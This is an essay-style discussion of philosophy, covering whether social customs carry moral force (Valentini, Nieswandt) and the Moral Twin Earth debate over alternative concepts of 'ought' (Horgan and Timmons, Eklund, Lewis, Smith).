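Valentini (2024), in *Do Socially Constructed Norms have Moral Force?*, argues that a custom can be morally binding by itself. What she calls the deflationary view denies this, holding that we should follow a custom only when doing so prevents harm, meets people's legitimate expectations, or avoids taking unfair advantage of them. Valentini thinks this view leaves something out. She feels obliged to take off her shoes in a Hindu temple, and would feel the same if they were brand new and clean. Or suppose that while you are away from your campsite, a neighbour cooks lunch in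 one of your pots, washes it and puts it back. You lose nothing, and a society could have had property rules that allowed such borrowing, yet the neighbour seems to have wronged you slightly by not asking.

She explains this by arguing that we owe respect to people's commitments, by which she means the settled intentions that shape how they live. A social norm exists because enough people believe in a requirement and are committed to having it guide everyone's behaviour, so someone who breaks the norm fails to respect their commitment. The commitment creates a duty only if it is genuine and morally permissible and respecting it would not be too burdensome. Even then, other considerations can outweigh the duty.

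On this account, the atheist has the duty even without sharing the worshippers' commitment, because the duty comes from respect for that commitment. Valentini, in *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms*, adds that the duty is stronger when the commitment is more central to people's lives, so swearing in a sacred place is worse than jumping a bus queue. If Valentini is right, Ann also has some reason to send a thank-you note to the host who never opens his post, as long as people in her circle are still committed to the custom.

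The requirement of permissibility excludes a lot. A baker does not have to let a racist apprentice refuse to serve customers from ethnic minorities, however sincere the apprentice is. No one has to join a religion just because its members are committed to converting the world.

In *Must I Honor Your Convictions?*, Nieswandt (2024) doubts that other people's commitments create such duties at all. She imagines a neighbour who parades down the street every morning dressed only in the national flag and would like passers-by to stand briefly to attention. His commitment is genuine and harmless, and standing still takes almost no effort, but Nieswandt doesn't think she has even a weak duty to do it. If commitments are what matter, it is also unclear why it should matter whether a whole society shares them or only one man has them.

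Valentini could accept a very weak duty to the neighbour. She already thinks that a guest should take off his shoes in the home of someone committed to keeping it clean, which is a private commitment and not a social norm. But the difference between the two cases may also be that the host is entitled to decide how people behave in her home, while the neighbour has no such right over the street. The worshippers may have a similar right in their church, in which case the atheist, as a guest, should take off his hat. This explains the hat, the shoes and the borrowed pot without a general duty to respect commitments. It doesn't explain why a driver should stop at a red light on an empty road at night, another of Valentini's examples, but many people doubt that he should.

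Nieswandt also complains that Valentini never says how much of a burden is too much. Standing up for a national anthem takes little effort, but a pacifist may see it as endorsing war. Likewise, the atheist gives up nothing by taking off his hat, but a Sikh man who wears a turban as part of his faith would give up something important by uncovering his head. Here the congregation's commitment conflicts with his own, and it seems reasonable to make an exception for him. He can show respect in other ways, such as keeping quiet during the service.

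### Changing a custom

Learning that a custom is arbitrary does not by itself give anyone a reason to abandon it. Americans could have driven on the left, but that is no reason for them to start now. Learning that a custom is arbitrary does remove the argument that it should be kept because nothing else would work. Someone can also have good reason to follow a custom while trying to get rid of it, because justifying compliance with a convention is different from justifying the convention itself.

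How a reformer should act depends on what is wrong with the custom. If a church's rule about hats is merely inconvenient, a man who breaks it alone will probably just seem disrespectful, because he hasn't changed how the others understand a hat. He would do better to persuade the congregation to change together, as Swedish drivers did. If a custom is unjust, then on Valentini's account nobody has a duty to respect it, and one person's refusal can do some good immediately. A shopkeeper who serves people turned away by other shops helps them even if no other shopkeeper follows.

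Many customs solve a real problem in an unfair way. Suppose the people of a village often meet on a path too narrow for two, and the women always step aside for the men. Someone has to step aside, and any rule that picks one of them will prevent collisions. The villagers could instead have whoever is walking downhill give way. This rule would work at least as well, since it also covers meetings between two men or two women, and it would not treat women as less important.

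If Harman is right, a critic of the old rule has to argue from some moral framework, perhaps by showing the villagers that the rule conflicts with other principles they accept. A parametric universalist can also say that the men owe the women equal respect whatever anyone in the village believes.

A woman who decides on her own to stay on the path risks a collision, because the man coming towards her expects her to move. A man can start stepping aside without anyone else's agreement. If the woman steps aside too, at worst they both end up standing in the grass.

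## Whether another community could have a different concept of "ought"

The villagers on the narrow path could argue about who ought to step aside because they all understood "ought" the same way. Now suppose another community used the word for the same purposes as we do but applied it to different acts.

In a thought experiment, Ann promises a dying friend that she will spend his savings on a monument to his dog. After his death she learns that the money could save ten lives at a local hospital. Everyone on Earth thinks she ought to give it to the hospital, while everyone on a distant planet thinks that a person in her position ought to build the monument. Otherwise the two peoples use "ought" in the same way. They usually do what they decide they ought to do, feel guilty when they don't, and settle disputes about what to do by working out what somebody ought to do.

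If both peoples mean the same thing by "ought", they disagree about the monument, and at least one of them is wrong. If they mean different things, both could be right. An American who says that football players wear helmets isn't contradicting a British person who says they don't, because they are talking about different games. The distant people have a different concept from ours only if their "ought" differs in meaning from ours in the way that American "football" differs from British "football".

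Speakers of Swapped English, who used "wrong" to mean permitted, were easy to translate because they still condemned torture. The distant people are harder to translate. They use "ought" to guide their actions, which suggests that it means ought, but the acts they apply it to suggest that it means something else.

### Moral Twin Earth

The philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons invented a case like this in the early 1990s to attack a form of moral realism. Moral realists think there are moral facts that are largely independent of what anyone thinks about them. Richard Boyd and David Brink added that moral facts belong to the natural world that science studies.

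An old objection to such views was that no scientific description means the same as "good". Boyd and Brink could answer that "water" doesn't mean the same as "H₂O" either, yet water is H₂O. Boyd thought moral words refer to natural properties much as "water" refers to H₂O, through causal connections between the property and people's use of the word. *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) gives a simple example: if our practice of praising acts responds to whether they maximize happiness, then "right" refers to maximizing happiness.

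The comparison with water brings a difficulty with it. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam had imagined Twin Earth, a planet where the stuff in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. The inhabitants call it "water", and their word refers to XYZ. If a visitor from Earth says "That isn't water" and an inhabitant says "Yes, it is", both are right. Horgan and Timmons replaced the chemical difference with a moral one. Applied to "ought", their argument goes like this:

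1. If Boyd's theory is correct, "ought" refers to whatever natural property causally regulates people's use of it.
2. On Earth, that property is having the best consequences.
3. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "ought" for the same purposes, but the property that regulates their use is conforming to certain duties, such as keeping promises.
4. So, if Boyd's theory is correct, the word refers to different properties on the two planets, and the two peoples are not really disagreeing about the monument.
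5. But they are really disagreeing.
6. So Boyd's theory is not correct.

Steps 2 and 3 only describe an imaginary case. Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, say they don't for a moment believe that all human beings would arrive at a single moral theory, however well they reasoned. They grant the claim to their opponents for the sake of argument.

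In that paper they tell the story with Martians. Horgan and Timmons think that if humans and Martians met and began to live and trade together, they would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about morality. They call a theory that denies this "chauvinistic", because it ties the meaning of a word too tightly to how one group uses it. They also cite Putnam's description of a colleague, whom they identify as Robert Nozick, who believed that all government spending on welfare was morally impermissible. Putnam disagreed. Both men had thought hard about the question, and neither seemed likely to change his mind. If different standards regulated their moral words, Boyd's theory would imply that they weren't contradicting each other.

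Step 5 rests on intuition. In 2013 the philosopher Jorn Sonderholm argued that such intuitions are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defended their argument against him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. The intuition may also come from a practical conflict. If someone from each planet advised Ann, she could not follow both, so the advisers would have something to quarrel about even if each spoke truly in their own language. The quarrel doesn't prove that the two words have the same meaning, because people can oppose each other without contradicting each other.

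In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Väyrynen (2018) argues that Boyd's theory was never vulnerable to the objection. For Boyd, a word refers to a property only if the causal connections between them tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. This condition is stricter than step 1 suggests, because people must be gaining knowledge of the property, not merely reacting to it.

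### Which "ought" to follow

Suppose the two words refer to different properties after all. We can then write the other people's word as "ought*". Ann ought to give the money to the hospital, and she ought* to build the monument. Both statements are true, but she has only enough money to do one of these things.

Matti Eklund's book *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) is about this problem. In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026), he uses "normative role" for whatever distinguishes the use of words like "ought" from the use of ordinary descriptive words. Two concepts are conflicting alternatives if they have the same normative role but pick out different properties, as "ought" and "ought*" do here.

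Ann might ask which of the two she ought to follow. We can tell her that she ought to do what she ought to do, but the other people can tell her, just as truly, that she ought* to do what she ought* to do. If she asks for a reason to prefer our concept, we may find one, but they may find a reason* to prefer theirs. Asking which concept is "better", "correct" or "rational" doesn't help if those words have alternatives of the same kind. Eklund calls this an "alarming symmetry", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Tristram McPherson.

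The answer to Ann's question need not always favour our own concept. If thinking in terms of "ought*" made people kinder, perhaps we ought to think that way. But we would be recommending this by our own standard, and the other people could still ask whether anyone ought* to accept it.

We can compare driving on the left with driving on the right by counting crashes, because people who prefer different sides still agree that crashes are bad. But the standards for comparing "ought" with "ought*" are themselves in dispute.

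Someone who accepts Harman's relativism may have expected the symmetry, and Eklund points out that even a moral realist can accept that there are equally objective facts about what people ought to do and what they ought* to do. The symmetry is a problem for what he calls ardent realism. As Drake (2020) explains in a review of the 2017 book, ardent realists are moved by the thought that reality itself favours certain ways of valuing and acting. They need our "ought", or somebody's, to have a special status that the alternatives lack.

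Eklund thinks it is hard even to say what it would be for one concept of "ought" to be privileged. If a privileged concept is one that people ought to use, there will also be an alternative status, privileged*, which belongs to the concepts people ought* to use. If being privileged is instead a purely descriptive feature, Ann can know which concept has it and still wonder which to follow. Eklund mentions the possibility that one concept is privileged in a way that nobody can express, but calls this rather desperate. He suspects that there may be no further question for Ann to ask.

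All this assumes that two concepts can have the same role but pick out different properties. Several philosophers have tried to show that they can't, or at least that such concepts would not differ much.

### Properties that are easier to mean

Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, in that things which share them really resemble one another. Having a certain mass or electric charge is highly natural, while being either a dog or a teapot is not. He thought that when people's use of a word fits several properties about equally well, the word refers to the most natural of them. Philosophers often call natural properties reference magnets for this reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis* describes how he used the same idea to explain why English speakers count as using an ordinary grammar even for sentences too long for anyone to say.

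Naturalness can explain why some words keep their meaning when people use them differently. If one community calls men tall from 180 centimetres and another from 185, they probably mean slightly different things by "tall", because neither height marks a real division among men. But if two communities have different tests for gold and sometimes disagree about a particular ring, they probably still mean the same metal by "gold".

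Billy Dunaway and McPherson argued in 2016 that "ought" could be more like "gold" than "tall". If some moral property is natural enough, our word and the other community's word could both refer to it, even though the two communities apply the words to different acts.

As an illustration, we could score each property out of 100 for how well it fits each community's use of "ought".

| What "ought" might refer to | Fit with use on Earth | Fit with use on Moral Twin Earth |
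|---|---|---|
| Having the best consequences | 95 | 70 |
| Conforming to certain duties | 70 | 95 |
| A third, more natural property | 85 | 85 |

If only use mattered, "ought" would refer on Earth to having the best consequences and on Moral Twin Earth to conforming to duties. If the third property gets 15 extra points for being natural, it has 100 points on both planets. Both peoples' words then refer to it, and each people is sometimes wrong about what it ought to do. With only 5 extra points, the third property would have 90, and the words would refer to different things. The solution therefore works only if one candidate is much more natural than its rivals and the two peoples use the word in fairly similar ways.

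The solution also works only if the most natural candidate is the right one. If producing the most pleasure is a simple and highly natural property, while any property that takes account of fairness is complicated, "ought" might refer to producing the most pleasure. Everyone who thought that fairness mattered for its own sake would then be mistaken, merely because fairness is hard to define. Defenders of the solution can reply that the property we really ought to be guided by is itself highly natural. This may be true, but it doesn't follow from the idea of resemblance.

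Another form of Eklund's question also remains. Naturalness, as Lewis describes it, is a descriptive feature. Even if one property is so natural that nobody could easily use "ought" to mean anything else, that by itself explains what people are talking about when they say "ought", but not why they should do what has that property.

### Meaning fixed by guidance

Another way to give both peoples the same concept is to start from their shared use of the word to guide their actions. The British philosopher Ralph Wedgwood holds, roughly, that anyone who accepts "I ought to build the monument" is committed to planning to build it. The word "ought" then refers to whatever property makes such plans correct. The people of Moral Twin Earth use their word to form plans in the same way, so it refers to the same property as ours. If it is correct for Ann to plan to help the hospital, then they are wrong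 about the monument rather than talking about something else.

Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, reaches a similar result for the concept of moral wrongness by a different route. He starts from radical interpretation, the task of working out what people think from their behavior and experience, and holds that the best interpretation is the one that makes them most reasonable. He combines this with assumptions about what is in fact reasonable. Suppose it is reasonable to blame people only for wrong acts. If a distant people blame one another for doing what they call "wrong", we make them more reasonable by taking their word to mean wrong than by taking it to mean, say, against the local rules. They may still be badly mistaken about which acts are wrong.

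Unlike the appeal to naturalness, this explanation makes it no accident that the word picks out something that matters. But it relies on words such as "correct" and "reasonable", and an opponent will say that these have alternatives too. An interpreter from Moral Twin Earth could look for the interpretation that makes us most reasonable*, and conclude that our word and theirs both refer to wrongness*. Williams can answer that if his theory is right, "reasonable" has the same meaning on both planets. This makes his theory consistent, but someone who doubts that the two peoples share such a concept has no independent reason to accept it.

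Eklund has doubts about the whole strategy. He finds it mysterious how a word's power to motivate people could determine which property it refers to. He also thinks the role's level of detail matters. The British philosopher R. M. Hare described moral judgements as prescribing action, applying to all similar cases, and overriding other considerations, and he tried to derive a form of consequentialism from these features. A role this detailed might determine what a word refers to, but a community could guide itself by judgements with a slightly different role. Its members might, for example, let a judgement override everything else without applying it to all similar cases.

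Such a community would have no word that exactly matched "ought", so it would not have a conflicting alternative in Eklund's strict sense. But its judgements could still lead its members to act differently from us, and someone who knew both systems could wonder which to live by. Eklund calls this the problem of an embarrassment of riches. It suggests that fixing the meaning of "ought" would not be enough to show that people had to have that concept. They might instead have guided themselves by asking what was honourable or lucky.

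### What we would be disposed to value

Lewis explained value in terms of people's desires. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), he proposed that values are exactly the things people like us would be disposed to value under ideal conditions.

For Lewis, a person values something only if he wants to want it. An addict who wants a drug but wishes that he didn't does not value it. The ideal conditions are those of full imaginative acquaintance, in which a person imagines as vividly and thoroughly as possible what it would be like for the thing to exist or happen. To find out whether friendship is a value, for example, Ann should imagine life with and without it in detail, and see whether she then wants to want friendship.

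Ann also needs to know who "we" are. Lewis thought that people who call something a value make several claims at once, some stronger than others. Ann may mean that all human beings are disposed to value friendship, or that nearly all are, or at least that she and the person she is talking to are. If the strongest claim is false, she can fall back on a weaker one.

Lewis's theory of value is about what is valuable, and doesn't directly settle what anyone ought to do. According to *What Would Lewis Do?*, Lewis rejected consequentialism as an account of everyday ethics. But his theory raises the same question about alternatives, because people might have had different dispositions. Lewis imagined that we might have been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze. If values are whatever people are disposed to value, it seems that these would then have been values, which is hard to believe.

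A technical change to the definition appears to remove the problem. The change makes "value" refer to what we are disposed to value as things actually are. When we imagine people who prize seasickness, we then judge seasickness by our own dispositions, so it is still not a value in their world.

Lewis thought this change made the worry harder to express but did not remove it. The imaginary people could define "value" in the same way, as what they are actually disposed to value. Their word would follow the same rule as ours, just as "water" on Twin Earth, like ours, refers to the stuff in the local rivers. In one good sense they would mean by "value" what we mean, and they would speak truly in calling seasickness a value.

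Sentences that sound strange to us could also be true in Swapped English, but only because its speakers use different words for the same opinions. People disposed to value seasickness, by contrast, would really try to cultivate a desire for it. Lewis was disturbed by the possibility that only our own dispositions make us right and them wrong.

Lewis concluded that if a value must be something that would have been a value no matter what people were like, then strictly speaking there are no values. But he was willing to speak less strictly and use the word "values" for what we are in fact disposed to value, because that comes close enough to what people had in mind.

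Lewis remarked that "it won't help to juggle terms" by calling our disposition to value the right things a part of rationality. Michael Smith (1989), writing for the same symposium, replied that we need the connection with reason to make sense of moral disapproval. When we call someone malignant, we mean that there is something wrong with him. If we meant only that he is disposed differently from us, Smith thought, it would be like remarking that he is from Berlin. Smith contrasted this with etiquette. He thought its devotees simply avoid people who ignore it, and do not really regard them as mistaken.

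On Smith's version of the theory, an act is right if a person would want to do it after deliberating by valid principles of reason. One such principle might be that if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, you have some reason to do so. People who prized seasickness and petty sleaze might then be reasoning badly. Smith also denied that a disposition must be arbitrary just because we can't justify it any further. Our readiness to answer "12" when asked what 7 + 5 is eventually rests on dispositions we simply have, but few people think this makes arithmetic arbitrary.

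This reply depends on there being valid principles of the kind Smith describes. He admits that if there are none, every judgement that an act is right is, strictly speaking, false. And if "reason" has an alternative, reason*, people who ignore others' pain might violate the principles of reason while respecting those of reason*. Smith explains better than Lewis why people feel that moral critics are pointing out a mistake, but he hasn't shown that everyone would have to agree that it is a mistake.

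Sean Holland has extended the Moral Twin Earth argument to theories that explain value by people's responses. If two communities had different dispositions, such a theory might imply that they meant different things by "value" and so never disagreed about it. *Problems for moral twin earth arguments* replies that Holland's argument works only against theories that connect value to people's responses directly. Lewis's definition seems to do this. His flexible "we" helps a little, because two people from different communities can begin by claiming to speak for everyone and so contradict each other. But if neither claim holds for everyone, each may be left with a true claim about their own community.

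### Deciding what to do

Some recent replies to Eklund use expressivism, the view that moral sentences mainly express attitudes or plans rather than describe facts. Camil Golub argued in 2022 that an expressivist can be an ardent realist. Golub said we can ignore another people's concept if it doesn't compete with ours. If it does compete, we can argue about the monument by ordinary moral reasoning. If we show that Ann ought to help the hospital, we will have shown that our claims about what she ought to do are true and the other people's are false.

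Eklund replied in 2026 that Golub hasn't explained why the other people's claims would be false. If the world makes them false, a realist who rejects expressivism can say the same. If they are false because the role of "ought" determines what it refers to, all the doubts about that idea still apply. Golub also relies on the notion of an acceptable standard of reasoning, and Eklund sees no reason why "acceptable" should lack an alternative when "ought" has one. This seems right. We can use moral argument to work out what Ann ought to do, but the difficulty was that people on the other planet could argue just as well about what she ought* to do.

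Justin Clarke-Doane and Olle Risberg use a similar idea without trying to save ardent realism. On their view, Ann can know everything about what she ought to do and what she ought* to do, and still face the question of what to do. They think she has to answer this question by making a decision, because there is no further fact for her to discover. This explains why the question still seems open after she has learned all the facts.

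Eklund doesn't rule this out, and he considers it quite different from trying to show that reality favours one concept. He notes that someone might still try to distinguish what to do from what to do*. But if the question is a practical one, it is hard to see what difference the star could make, since Ann has one sum of money and it will go either to the hospital or to the monument.
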